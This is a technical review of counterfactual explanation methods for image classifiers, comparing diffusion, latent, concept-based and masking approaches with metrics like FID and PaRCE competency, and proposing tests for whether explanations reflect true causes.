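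A single pair can't show that an error is common. The researchers first tried to generate more examples with an image-editing model, but it often failed to follow their instructions. They then collected 50 real photographs from the internet for each suspected error and ran ResNet-50 on them.

To repair the errors, they split each set of 50 photographs into 25 for training and 25 for testing. They added the 25 training photographs to the ImageNet training set and retrained only the network's last linear layer, for 16 passes through the data. This could change how the network weighs its existing features but couldn't add new ones.

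| New photographs | Error rate on all 50 | Fall in test error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Young bald eagles | 88% | 40% |
| Painted wooden spoons | 74% | 32% |
| Closed-toe sandals | 48% | 16% |

The falls in error rate are almost certainly percentage points, since 40%, 32% and 16% are exactly 10, 8 and 4 of the 25 test photographs. If the test photographs were as difficult as the full sets, the error rate after retraining was still about 48% for the eagles, 42% for the spoons and 32% for the sandals. The eagle result is the most convincing. For the sandals, a net gain of four photographs could easily be chance.

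The check on new photographs is the best part of the study, because it measures an error rate instead of relying on an impression from one picture. It confirms that these groups are hard for ResNet-50, but it is weaker evidence about why. Young eagles differ from adults in more than their heads, and an error rate for adult eagles would have shown how much of the 88% error rate is due to age. A stricter test would whiten only the head in the 50 photographs and count how many of the model's answers change.

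The success of the retraining doesn't confirm the explanation about white heads either, because adding photographs of young eagles can improve accuracy on them, whatever made them difficult. The study also doesn't report accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs after retraining, which a developer would want to know before using the retrained network.

LDCE was slow, taking 156 seconds to generate a batch of four counterfactuals on one graphics card. It sometimes produced blurry pictures or distorted people, especially when the photograph contained several objects. The random noise in step 1 also affects which features change, so the researchers recommend generating several counterfactuals per photograph. If all of them whiten the eagle's head, the head is more likely to explain the error than if only one does.

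### What the 2026 methods improve

Newer methods deal with four weaknesses of diffusion-based counterfactuals. The first is that edits spread over the whole picture. If the hair, the background and the mouth all change, nobody can tell which change mattered. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the edit with two masks, recomputed at every denoising step. One mask selects the 5% or 10% of pixels where the gradient of the classifier's loss on the estimated clean image is largest. Only these pixels of the noisy image follow the guided edit, and the rest return to a noised copy of the original. A smaller mask inside this one controls which changes appear in the clean image that the classifier receives.

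MaskDiME builds on DiME, a 2022 method that runs the full denoising process at every step to get a clean image. MaskDiME uses the one-step estimate instead, which makes it more than 30 times faster. The estimate alone produced poor images, but stronger guidance restored most of the lost quality, and adding the masks made the images more realistic than DiME's. Guo and colleagues report that the masks can be inaccurate on datasets with many classes, where the classifier's gradients are noisy.

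A second weakness is that errors in the one-step estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to predict the clean image directly. It mixes 60% of the original image with 40% noise and edits this mixture up to 15 times at the same noise level, rather than reducing the noise step by step as is usual. It stops as soon as the target class has a probability of at least 0.85. More than 99% of the successful edits needed ten rounds or fewer.

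FiRe was about three times faster than MaskDiME and used about an eighth of the computation. On chest X-rays, it removed pacemakers, which a classifier can use as a shortcut, and changed the classifier's answer every time. Its extra network needs training on each new dataset, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four graphics cards.

The third weakness concerns latent methods, which are fast but alter regions that should stay the same, because the decoder never reproduces a photograph exactly. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region. They also adjust the classifier's guidance when it works against the generator. Their generator supplies a direction of movement $v$ at each step, and the classifier supplies a push $u$. When the two conflict, they split $u$ into a part parallel to $v$ and a part at right angles to it, and shrink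 only the parallel part:

$$\hat u = u_\perp + (1-\beta)\, u_\parallel, \qquad \beta = \min\!\big(1,\, -2\cos(u, v)\big)$$

When the conflict is mild, at a cosine of −0.1, 80% of the opposing part remains, and at −0.5 or below, none of it does. In a test on smiling faces, removing the opposing part completely lowered the share of edits that reached the target from 99.6% to 95.6%, while leaving it in full made the images less realistic. CLEAR ran 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and needed no training of its own.

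The table compares these methods on one task, adding or removing a smile in portraits. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real images, so lower is better. Methods that copy most of the original pixels get a low FID almost automatically. Split FID reduces this advantage by comparing the counterfactuals with photographs of other people.

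| Method | FID | Split FID | Attributes changed | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 2.63 | 97.0% |
| LDCE | 13.6 | 25.8 | 2.44 | not reported |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 18.1 | 1.41 | 99.4% |
| FiRe | 1.98 | 17.9 | 1.22 | 99.9% |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 17.4 | 1.30 | 99.6% |

The three 2026 methods are clearly better than the older two, LDCE and DiME, and hardly differ from one another in quality. They look five to nine times better on FID, but only about a third better on split FID. None of these numbers measures whether the edited feature caused the classifier's answer, and Guo and colleagues point out that the field generally has no ground truth for this.

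Some methods avoid the one-step estimate by guiding the edit with a classifier that works on noisy images. The need for such a classifier is the fourth weakness. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a layer of named concepts into the denoising network. The network predicts from the noisy image whether the person is, for example, smiling or young. When a user changes one of these values, the network denoises towards the changed description. On portraits, this method, C-VCE, changed pixels 31% less than a latent version of DVCE. It reached its target in 97.9% of cases, against 99.8% for the latent DVCE.

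C-VCE also suppresses combinations of features that are rare in its training data. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women's faces, C-VCE succeeded in 1.3% of cases and the comparison method in 74.8%. This suppression keeps the pictures plausible, but errors often occur on such rare combinations. In addition, the denoising network's concepts shape the edit, while a classifier's gradients determine only where in the picture it can occur. This makes C-VCE less suitable for explaining why an existing classifier made a particular mistake.

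### Aiming at competency instead of a class

All of these methods need a target class or attribute. To explain low competency instead, one would replace the classifier's loss with a competency term such as $-\ln\hat\rho(\hat x_0)$. PaRCE is differentiable, so the gradient exists, and FiRe's stopping rule would carry over almost unchanged, with the competency threshold in place of the target probability. None of the papers above tests this, and several parts would need to change:

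- LDCE's filter compares the classifier's gradient with a prompt for the target class. Without a target class there is nothing to compare, so the operator would have to drop the filter or choose a class after all.
- The masks in MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR assume that the cause is local. An overexposed sign needs correction everywhere, but a mask covering 10% of the pixels would leave most of the glare in place, and CLEAR would copy it back from the original.
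- The early estimates of the clean image are often blurry. If PaRCE's autoencoder rebuilds smooth pictures easily, their scores would be too high and the search could stop too soon.
- A general diffusion model treats an astronaut as a perfectly natural thing to photograph. Only the competency score would push it out of a lunar image, whereas a diffusion model trained on the classifier's own images would help to remove it.

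A developer who knows the label could combine both targets by multiplying the true class's softmax probability by PaRCE's familiarity factor. The product would exceed 0.8 only if the classifier favoured the right class and the image looked familiar.

Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make a closely related proposal. They keep a target class $y$ and add limits on the two kinds of uncertainty that entropy can separate:

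$$\max_{x'} \; p(y \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_{\text{data}}(x') \approx 0, \quad U_{\text{model}}(x') \approx 0$$

Low data uncertainty keeps the counterfactual away from regions where classes overlap, and low model uncertainty keeps it near the training data, where separately trained models agree. One version of the method uses only these two uncertainty terms, and another adds a term for the distance to the original image.

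The limits matter because a high average probability can hide disagreement between models. If nine of ten models give "tiger" a probability of almost 1 and one gives it almost 0, the average is still about 0.9, but the picture would exceed the limit on model uncertainty. Sokol and colleagues also average the model uncertainty over a small area around the counterfactual, to place it well inside a region with plenty of training data.

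The approach was tested only on tabular data, where it was highly competitive with existing methods. Photographs would be harder, because searching over pixels can lower the model's uncertainty through changes people can't see, as CLUE's developers found. Uncertainty estimates also depend on the type of model. A linear classifier, for example, becomes more certain as a point moves away from the boundary between classes, even where there are no training data. An image version would need a generator and a reliable measure of model uncertainty.

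### Naming the concept that would correct the answer

A developer may be able to explain an error without generating a new image. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) look for a change in named concepts that would correct the prediction. In one example, a network labels a zebra as an African hunting dog, and the explanation is that more "stripes" would correct the label.

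1. Collect about 100 images with each concept and 100 without it.
2. Pass them through the network and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups of feature vectors. The direction at right angles to its boundary represents the concept.
3. Scale each direction so that one unit equals the largest amount of the concept in the example images. Call the result $c_i$.
4. For a misclassified image with feature vector $v$ and true class $y$, find the weights $w_i$ that minimise
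$$\mathcal L\Big(y,\; v + \sum_i w_i c_i\Big) + \alpha \|w\|_1 + \beta \|w\|_2$$

The first term is the network's loss on the true class after the change. The other terms keep the weights small and most of them close to zero, so the explanation includes only a few concepts. The sign of a large weight shows whether adding the concept (positive) or removing it (negative) would help correct the error. The method also prevents changes that make no sense, such as adding water to a picture that already contains it.

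Abid and colleagues tested the method on 20 networks with planted flaws. One network's training pictures showed dogs only in snow, so it often failed on dogs elsewhere. When a network misclassified a picture that lacked the planted concept, such as snow, that concept was among the method's top three explanations in 95% of cases. For a network without the flaw, the method gave the same concept in only 4% of cases, which is good evidence that it responds to what a network has learned. Changing one concept at a time did almost as well, at 91%.

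A network that identifies skin conditions misclassified 24 pictures of allergic contact dermatitis on dark skin. For 23 of them, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would most help correct the prediction. This explanation is plausible because the training set had 24 dark-skin pictures of this condition and 259 from the lightest skin types. The useful response is to collect more pictures of dark skin.

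An explanation takes less than 0.3 seconds on an ordinary processor, but the method can name only concepts that someone has put in the list. For the young eagles, a developer would probably need to add a concept such as "white head" to the 170 that Abid and colleagues used for natural photographs, and may not think of it until a counterfactual image has shown it. When the right concept is missing, the method tends to return related ones. The changed feature vector may also not correspond to any possible photograph, and a developer can't inspect it as they would a picture.

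### Removing parts of the image

Another way to avoid generating new content is to cover parts of the photograph until the true class wins. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, call their version SEDC-T:

1. Divide the image into segments of similar pixels.
2. Replace each segment in turn with the image's average colour or a blurred version, and run the classifier.
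3. Keep the replacement that most improves the true class's score relative to the predicted class's score.
4. Try adding each remaining segment to it. The search can go back to an earlier combination if that one looks better.
5. Stop when the classifier chooses the true class. The covered segments are the explanation.

The method needs only the classifier's scores, so it works even on a model whose internals are hidden. Vermeire and Martens applied it to 30 photographs of tigers that a network had labelled tiger cats, and it found an explanation for 29 of them. In the examples they show, the covered segments were parts of the head and fur, not the background. For a beacon that the network had labelled a missile, the decisive segment contained clouds that resembled an exhaust plume.

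In a larger test on 2,121 errors, the method reached the true class within 15 seconds in 86% of cases. This figure measures how often the search succeeds. It doesn't show that the covered segments caused the errors, because grey patches are unusual in photographs and may themselves change a network's answer.

Removing parts of an image can reveal misleading content, such as the clouds, but not missing content. For example, a model may misclassify a young eagle because it lacks a white head, and covering parts of the image cannot add one. To explain such errors, the developer needs a method that can add content, either by generating an image or by adding a concept.

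Many of the failed searches involved questionable labels. ImageNet has one label per photograph, and some pictures labelled "mouse" show a computer mouse on a desk. The network predicted "desk" in 57 of the cases, and the search failed in 36 of them. In another picture, the network still didn't predict "mouse" when everything except the mouse was covered. Before generating a counterfactual for a logged error, the developer should check that the recorded label is the only reasonable one, because otherwise the search may explain a mistake the classifier didn't make.

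## Testing whether the counterfactual shows the real cause

A counterfactual can have a high competency score and a correct label and still point to the wrong cause. For example, if it removes both glare and harmless noise from a photo of an overexposed sign, someone comparing it with the original could blame the noise. The explanation is faithful only if the change it shows is the one that affects the model's output.

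Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, and that the two differ in the meaning of the change. A test of faithfulness therefore needs something besides the score that the search was raising, such as a second model, a known cause or a person's judgement.

### Five properties and seven metrics

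Pohland and Tomlin judge their counterfactuals by five properties that researchers also use for class-change counterfactuals: validity, proximity, sparsity, realism and speed.

Validity means that the counterfactual has the intended effect, here a high competency score. The success rate measures this as the percentage of counterfactuals that score above the threshold. Proximity means that the new image stays close to the original, as measured by LPIPS, the perceptual distance that Image Gradient Descent (IGD) also uses in its loss.

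Sparsity means that few features change. Pohland and Tomlin measure it with two cosine similarities, one between the classifier's feature vectors for the two images and one between the autoencoder's latent vectors. They average each over valid counterfactuals only. Cosine similarity is an odd measure of sparsity because it depends on a vector's direction, not on how many entries change. Changing one entry of (1, 1, 1, 1) to get (1, 1, 1, 3) gives a similarity of 0.87, but doubling all four entries gives the maximum of 1.

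Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, use a more direct measure. They describe each image by meaningful attributes, such as 40 attributes of a face, and compute the vector of differences $\Delta$ between the two images:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{avg}|\Delta|}{\max|\Delta|}$$

The average leaves out the largest entry. In the example above, the single change gets a sparsity of 1 and the fourfold change gets 0.

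Realism means that the counterfactual could pass for a real image. Both metrics for it compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones, using the features of a network trained on ordinary photographs. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

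The subscripts stand for real and generated. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

The kernel inception distance (KID) compares the images in pairs. If $k$ measures how similar the features of two images are, then

$$\mathrm{KID} = \mathbb{E}[k(r, r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g, g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r, g)]$$

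where $r$ and $r'$ are real images and $g$ and $g'$ are generated ones. It is zero when the two sets have the same distribution of features, as far as $k$ can tell. FID tends to come out too high for small sets of images, and the standard estimate of KID doesn't have this bias. Lower is better for both.

Speed is the average time needed to produce one counterfactual.

### Results for the five methods

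The table gives Pohland and Tomlin's results for 600 low-competency images per dataset. FGD stands for Feature Gradient Descent, Reco for Autoencoder Reconstruction, LGD for Latent Gradient Descent and LNN for Latent Nearest Neighbors.

| Dataset | Method | Success rate | LPIPS | Feature similarity | FID | KID | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar | Originals | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 10.81 | 21.67 | – |
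| | IGD | 80.00% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 12.39 | 19.38 | 1.19 |
| | FGD | 81.33% | 0.13 | 0.99 | 10.97 | 15.82 | 3.16 |
| | Reco | 88.67% | 0.59 | 0.95 | 2.63 | 2.05 | 0.005 |
| | LGD | 98.33% | 0.59 | 0.95 | 2.61 | 2.06 | 1.05 |
| | LNN | 99.50% | 0.60 | 0.90 | close to LGD | 2.26 | 0.007 |
| Signs | Originals | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 29.79 | 82.23 | – |
| | IGD | 98.33% | 0.01 | 0.54 | 83.64 | 315.99 | 2.89 |
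| | FGD | 95.83% | 0.02 | 0.81 | 80.11 | 297.85 | 5.40 |
| | Reco | 74.67% | 0.49 | 0.59 | 8.65 | 8.23 | 0.014 |
| | LGD | 100.00% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 8.48 | 8.12 | 4.27 |
| | LNN | 91.33% | 0.53 | 0.41 | 9.18 | 8.72 | 0.016 |

LGD is the most reliable method across the two datasets, with 590 successes on the lunar images and 600 on the signs. The three methods that decode an image from the latent space (Reco, LGD and LNN) produce images much closer to real ones than the low-competency originals. The two pixel methods, IGD and FGD, produce images that are far closer to the originals, but they make the signs much less realistic. They change the realism of the lunar images little, and for IGD, realism rises by one metric and falls by the other.

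Latent similarity on the signs was 0.99 for both pixel methods, 0.88 for Reco and LGD, and 0.58 for LNN. LNN scored lowest because it replaces the image with a different one.

The similarity figures aren't strictly comparable between methods, because each leaves out the images on which its method failed. For the signs, Reco's figure covers 448 images, while LGD's covers all 600, including the 152 on which Reco failed.

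### How to recognise an adversarial result

IGD on the signs shows the typical pattern of an adversarial change. The pictures (LPIPS 0.01) and the autoencoder's latent vectors hardly change, but the classifier's feature vectors turn by about 57 degrees on average (cosine similarity 0.54). The classifier becomes confident even though a person still sees the same bad photograph.

FID nearly triples even though each picture changes very little, probably because FID compares whole sets of pictures. If the search adds a similar faint pattern to every sign, the pictures all shift in the same direction and move the average, whereas random changes would mostly cancel out.

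A large change in the features is suspicious when the picture barely changes. Low feature similarity isn't enough on its own, because LGD's similarity on the signs is 0.56, almost the same as IGD's, but its pictures also change visibly and become more realistic.

Even this check misses some cases. On the lunar images, IGD changed the pictures just as little, but feature similarity stayed at 0.98. The classifier's top softmax probability on those images is usually close to one already, so the search probably had to raise PaRCE's familiarity factor. Small pixel changes can do that by lowering the autoencoder's reconstruction loss, without changing the classifier's features. Comparing the score's two factors before and after the search would show whether this happened.

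Hvilshøj and colleagues found more generally that tiny, adversarial-like changes often score better than they should on common metrics. Ranking the five methods on the signs by success rate and LPIPS alone would put IGD at or near the top, but Pohland and Tomlin rightly conclude that it is probably not very useful for explanation.

### What a high success rate proves

For IGD, FGD and LGD, the success rate measures how often a search for a high score finds one. This is useful because a failed search gives no explanation. But the success rate depends only on the score that guides the search, so a result that gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring still counts as a success.

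Reco and LNN don't optimise the score, so their success rates are somewhat more informative. But they are circular in the same way as LGD's, because the same autoencoder generates the image and provides the familiarity factor.

LNN decodes calibration images, which are real and familiar, and 91.33% of its results on the signs pass the threshold. All of LGD's results pass, so the classifier and autoencoder accept LGD's pictures more often than they accept reconstructions of real signs. This could be because the nearest neighbours of bad photographs are fairly poor photographs themselves. It could also be because LGD pushes scores higher than real signs would get. Scoring a random sample of decoded calibration images would help to tell which.

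The realism metrics have a similar problem. Their reference set is the calibration set, so for LNN they compare calibration images with decoded copies of calibration images. A method that ignored the original photograph and returned a random decoded calibration image should get about the same FID. Hvilshøj and colleagues also warn that a good generator can "fool" realism metrics with realistic samples unrelated to the input.

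*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* includes a random network as a check, on the hypothesis that a counterfactual method should make no meaningful changes to an image when the network is random. Reco and LNN can't pass this check because they don't use the classifier, so replacing its weights with random numbers wouldn't change their images.

LGD uses the classifier only if the reconstruction scores too low. Reco alone passed the threshold on 532 lunar images and 448 signs, so roughly 90% of LGD's lunar successes and 75% of its sign successes are essentially reconstructions. The remaining 58 lunar images and 152 signs are the ones to inspect, because they are the only ones where the classifier could have shaped the result much, and where an adversarial change in latent space is most likely. Any such change would barely show in the averages for all images.

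Pohland and Tomlin's direct evidence about causes comes from looking at the pictures. They report that the decoding methods often removed unfamiliar objects, replaced the 2 in the 20 km/h sign, and cleaned up noise and pixelation. They also describe reductions in excess brightness, contrast and saturation, but no corrections of images with too little of these properties, although the planted defects included such images. This evidence is encouraging and much better than the success rate, but they give no counts, and they knew what was wrong with each image when they looked at it.

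### A test with an independent source of truth

Antorán and colleagues avoided much of this circularity by building an artificial world in which they could compute the true uncertainty. They trained a generative model on real data and then treated it as if it were nature:

1. Train the model, called the ground-truth model, on real images and their labels together. It can then generate new labelled images, and for any image it gives the probability of each label.
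2. Generate an artificial dataset. Use it to train the Bayesian neural network and the separate VAE that CLUE needs.
3. Generate more artificial images, pick the ones on which the network is uncertain, and produce counterfactuals for them.
4. Ask the ground-truth model for its label probabilities on each counterfactual.

If the counterfactual resolves a real ambiguity, for example by closing the loop of a digit that could be a 3 or an 8, the ground-truth model's uncertainty about the label also falls. If the counterfactual only exploits a weakness in the network, that uncertainty should stay about the same, and the method gets no credit.

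For data uncertainty, the credit is the drop in the ground-truth model's entropy $H_{\text{gt}}$ from the original $x_0$ to the counterfactual $x_c$:

$$\Delta H_{\text{gt}} = H_{\text{gt}}(y \mid x_0) - H_{\text{gt}}(y \mid x_c)$$

Model uncertainty is a property of the network, so it has no true value in the artificial world. Antorán and colleagues measure it indirectly, by how much the network's prediction error drops relative to the ground-truth model's labels.

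A method could remove more uncertainty by simply changing the image more. They therefore tried many settings of each method and plotted the uncertainty removed against the total pixel change. Each method's result is the distance from its best setting to the ideal point, where all the uncertainty disappears without any change. After scaling, this distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2 + b^2}{2}}$$

where $a$ is the share of removable uncertainty that remains and $b$ is the size of the change as a share of the maximum. (The maxima come from the better-performing methods.) A perfect method gets 0. Returning the original image gives $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, for a result of 0.71.

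One experiment compared CLUE with two alternatives on handwritten digits. The masking method hides parts of the image and fills them in with a generative model. The sensitivity method changes the pixels in a single step, in the direction that reduces the network's uncertainty fastest. The last two columns come from a separate test on real digits, which had no independent ground truth.

| Method | Model uncertainty, independent test | Data uncertainty, independent test | Entropy removed, by the network's own estimate | Distance to nearest training image |
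|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 4.4 |
| Masking | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 4.9 |
| Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 6.9 |

Sensitivity removes almost as much uncertainty as CLUE and considerably more than masking by the network's own estimate, but in the independent test it does hardly better than returning the original image. Pohland and Tomlin's success rate also relies on the network's own estimate, so I wouldn't take it as evidence of faithfulness.

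CLUE's advantage is clearest for images. On data with few variables, masking often did better. For example, on the law students' grades, masking scored 0.36 and 0.51 against CLUE's 0.52 and 0.64 (lower is better).

The ground-truth model is itself a kind of VAE, which could favour methods that use one. Antorán and colleagues reply that masking also uses a VAE and would have the same advantage, and that the main result depends on the ground-truth model's label probabilities, which CLUE's VAE doesn't model. This reply works well for comparing CLUE with masking, but less well for comparing it with sensitivity, which has no generative model. Still, sensitivity's counterfactuals for real digits were also the furthest from the training images, which supports the same conclusion.

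The test covers ambiguity among familiar digits better than it covers unfamiliar content, because all the artificial images come from one source. With a small extension, it could test high-competency counterfactuals too. In an artificial world, the true competency of an image is simply the ground-truth probability of the class $\hat c$ that the classifier predicts:

$$\rho_{\text{gt}}(x') = p_{\text{gt}}(y = \hat c \mid x')$$

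Experimenters could train the classifier and PaRCE on artificial images and check whether $\rho_{\text{gt}}$ rises along with the estimated score. To include unfamiliar signs, they could generate 20 km/h signs with the ground-truth model and leave them out of the classifier's training set. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would require a generator that can produce convincing signs or lunar scenes.

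### When redrawing the image is enough

A small VAE can remove much of the network's uncertainty just by redrawing a digit. Antorán and colleagues therefore measure how much uncertainty CLUE's search explains by comparing the counterfactual with the redrawn digit, not the original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network's entropy is 0.9 for the original, 0.3 for the redrawn digit and 0.1 for the counterfactual. The search explains 0.2 of the 0.8 drop in entropy, and the other 0.6 came from the VAE failing to reproduce the original accurately.

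Under this rule, Reco explains nothing, because it only redraws the image without a search. I think the rule is too strict for PaRCE, where the autoencoder's failure to redraw an image is part of the reason for the low score. A reconstruction without the glare does show something that lowered the PaRCE score, but not that the glare made the classifier unreliable, since a small autoencoder will also remove stickers, scratches and harmless texture.

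The searches also did badly with the smallest VAEs, producing counterfactuals that either left the input nearly unchanged or changed it a lot while barely lowering the entropy. Datasets with more variables needed larger latent spaces before CLUE worked well, and a colour image of a road sign has many more variables than an image of a handwritten digit. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that methods built on pretrained decoders can drift away from the input, which makes their results harder to interpret.

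A practical remedy is to draw the counterfactual with one autoencoder and score it with another. If autoencoders of several sizes all remove the glare, but only the smallest removes a sticker, the glare is the better-supported explanation. PaRCE should keep its original autoencoder throughout, so that all pictures are scored the same way.

### Realistic changes that are still adversarial

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the problem persists with better generators. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue that a classifier's output can vary arbitrarily even among realistic images, so the smallest realistic change that flips a decision may exploit a local quirk. To detect this, they train a second network, from a different random start, to imitate the classifier. They then count how many successful counterfactuals also flip the second network's decision.

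In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to recognise smiles and planted a shortcut, a small copyright tag in the corner of the picture that usually appeared with one of the two labels. They compared their own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), with three earlier diffusion methods (DiME, ACE and FastDiME). SCE uses a smoothed copy of the classifier to guide its search.

| Method | Flipped the classifier | Of these, also flipped the second network | Errors removed by retraining |
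|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

DiME has an excellent flip rate, but only about 11% of all its attempts changed both networks' decisions. On a smile classifier without the planted tag, 91% of its flips also changed the other network's decision. Results on ordinary data may therefore be a poor guide to how a method behaves when the classifier relies on a shortcut, which is when an explanation matters most.

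The second-network test probably favours SCE somewhat, because SCE also searches against an imitation of the classifier. The last column is better evidence. A simulated user, who knows the right answers, labels the counterfactuals, and the classifier trains on them. The gain is the share of its errors that this removes on data without the planted link:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error rate before}}$$

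An adversarial pattern gives the classifier little to learn from, so it produces little gain.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues are more cautious about the second network in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (October 2026). They call such tests "necessary but not sufficient", because some adversarial patterns work on many networks at once. For example, with a blond-hair classifier, SCE's counterfactuals carried over to the second network more often than those of their new method, DiDAE (96.5% against 82.7%), but removed fewer errors (23.4% against 35.5%). In a random sample of faces, SCE often painted on masks and textures. The SCE figures come from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

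DiDAE represents an image as a list of components, changes one of them and decodes the result into a new image. It counts a counterfactual as verified only if the real classifier changes its decision and re-encoding the new image shows that the intended component moved in the intended direction. Most earlier tests lacked the second condition.

The researchers tested this on a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats, after filtering its training images so that a jet of water became a shortcut. A quick approximation predicted that changing the water-jet component would flip 444 decisions. After decoding, 109 decisions flipped, and 92 of those passed verification. Another component, automatically named "hertfordshire", had 309 predicted flips but only 4 verified ones. Without verification, it would have ranked second among the explanations.

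When they retrained the classifier with the counterfactuals for the components they judged misleading, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on pictures without a water jet, and from 98.8% to 99.3% on pictures with one, where there were fewer errors to fix. The shortcut was fairly easy to find, though, because they had planted it using the same water-jet component that the method then had to identify. A defect that doesn't correspond to any single component would be a harder test. On ImageNet photographs, the edits also often recomposed the whole scene, so even when an edit is verified to flip the prediction, a person may still be unsure which visible change mattered.

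How often counterfactuals are faithful depends partly on the classifier being explained. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, independent classifiers recognised the target class in well under half of the images made for most of these classifiers. The exception was a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes, where they recognised it in about 70%. An operator who expects to need explanations has some reason to choose such a classifier from the start.

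### Images far from the training data

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* raises a more basic objection to showing counterfactuals when model uncertainty is high. A trained model is a compact summary of its training data, so explaining the model gives a user little information about regions where there were no data. The paper proposes telling the user that the model lacks training on such inputs instead of showing a counterfactual. It reserves counterfactuals for cases where model uncertainty is low and data uncertainty is high.

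The evidence for using counterfactuals in that second situation is fairly good. The paper uses the nearest training example with a different label as the counterfactual. With the best of its uncertainty measures, these counterfactuals were closer when data uncertainty was higher on all ten tabular datasets, with rank correlations between −0.45 and −0.89. There is much less evidence for withholding images, and for handwritten digits it consists mainly of one test image.

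The objection seems to apply less when confidence is the target. The paper's counterfactuals show what would have changed the label. For a meaningless scribble, the label is close to arbitrary, so a different label is no more informative. A high-competency counterfactual shows what a similar image would look like if the model could handle it, which is still a sensible thing to ask about an unfamiliar image, such as the lunar scene with an astronaut.

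The objection still holds when the counterfactual keeps nothing recognisable from the original image. If the sign classifier receives a photograph of a cat, the autoencoder may return a speed limit sign that has nothing in common with it. The user learns only that the photograph isn't a sign, which would be clearer from a plain warning. So I would consider what the two images have in common, as well as the model's uncertainty, when deciding whether to show the counterfactual. It is worth showing if one nameable thing has changed and the rest of the scene remains. If restarting the search from slightly different points produces unrelated pictures, the system should show the warning instead.

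### A test protocol for planted causes

For the five defects that affect the whole picture, Pohland and Tomlin had what they needed for a stronger test than inspection. Every altered image $X$ came from a clean image $X_0$, so one can measure whether the counterfactual $X'$ returns the altered property to its clean value and whether it leaves the other properties unchanged.

The first requirement is a simple measurement $m$ for each property, made without the classifier or the autoencoder:

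| Property | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Brightness | Average pixel value |
| Contrast | Standard deviation of the grey values |
| Saturation | Average colour saturation |
| Noise | Typical difference between a pixel and the median of its neighbours |
| Pixelation | Size of the jumps at block edges compared with jumps inside blocks |

For the planted property, the recovery is

$$R = \frac{m(X) - m(X')}{m(X) - m(X_0)}$$

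A value of 1 means full correction, 0 means no correction, and a negative value means that the defect became worse. Values above 1 mean that the counterfactual went too far. For every other property $j$, the drift is

$$D_j = \frac{|m_j(X') - m_j(X_0)|}{s_j}$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of that property among the calibration images. The comparison is with the clean image because one alteration often affects several properties. For example, strong overexposure also flattens contrast.

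Suppose a clean sign has an average brightness of 0.45, the altered version 0.90 and the counterfactual 0.50. The recovery is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89, so the glare is almost gone. If saturation has also fallen from 0.30 in the clean sign to 0.18, and $s_j$ is 0.06, the drift is 2, which is large enough to mislead someone. (These numbers are also invented.)

The full test could run as follows:

1. Choose clean images that the classifier labels correctly with a high score, and encode and decode each one. The drift in these decoded images is the part that the autoencoder causes by itself.
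2. Apply one alteration to each image, in both directions where that is possible, and keep the cases in which the score falls below the threshold.
3. Generate a counterfactual with every method. Keep the failed searches in the results, so that a method can't improve its average by failing on hard images.
4. Calculate the recovery and the drift, and report them separately for each cause. Fix the limits for a pass beforehand, for example a recovery between 0.8 and 1.2 and no drift more than 0.5 above that of the decoded clean image.
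5. Add a decoy, a second alteration that hardly affects the classifier or its score. Blur is a natural candidate, because Pohland and Tomlin found that it often made little difference to accuracy. A faithful method should correct the harmful defect and leave the decoy in place.
6. Apply the suggested correction directly to the altered image with ordinary editing software, and check whether the score and the accuracy rise.

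I expect Reco to do well on recovery and badly on the decoy, because it redraws everything in the style of the training images. LGD should behave similarly whenever the reconstruction already passes the threshold.

Step 6 is the most direct test of the cause because it produces the image without the autoencoder. If darkening the overexposed sign restores a correct, confident answer, brightness was the problem. A failure is harder to interpret because glare can turn parts of a sign pure white, and darkening turns them grey without bringing back the digits. Noise and pixelation also destroy detail, so it may be better to test them by adding them to the clean image in small steps and seeing where accuracy drops.

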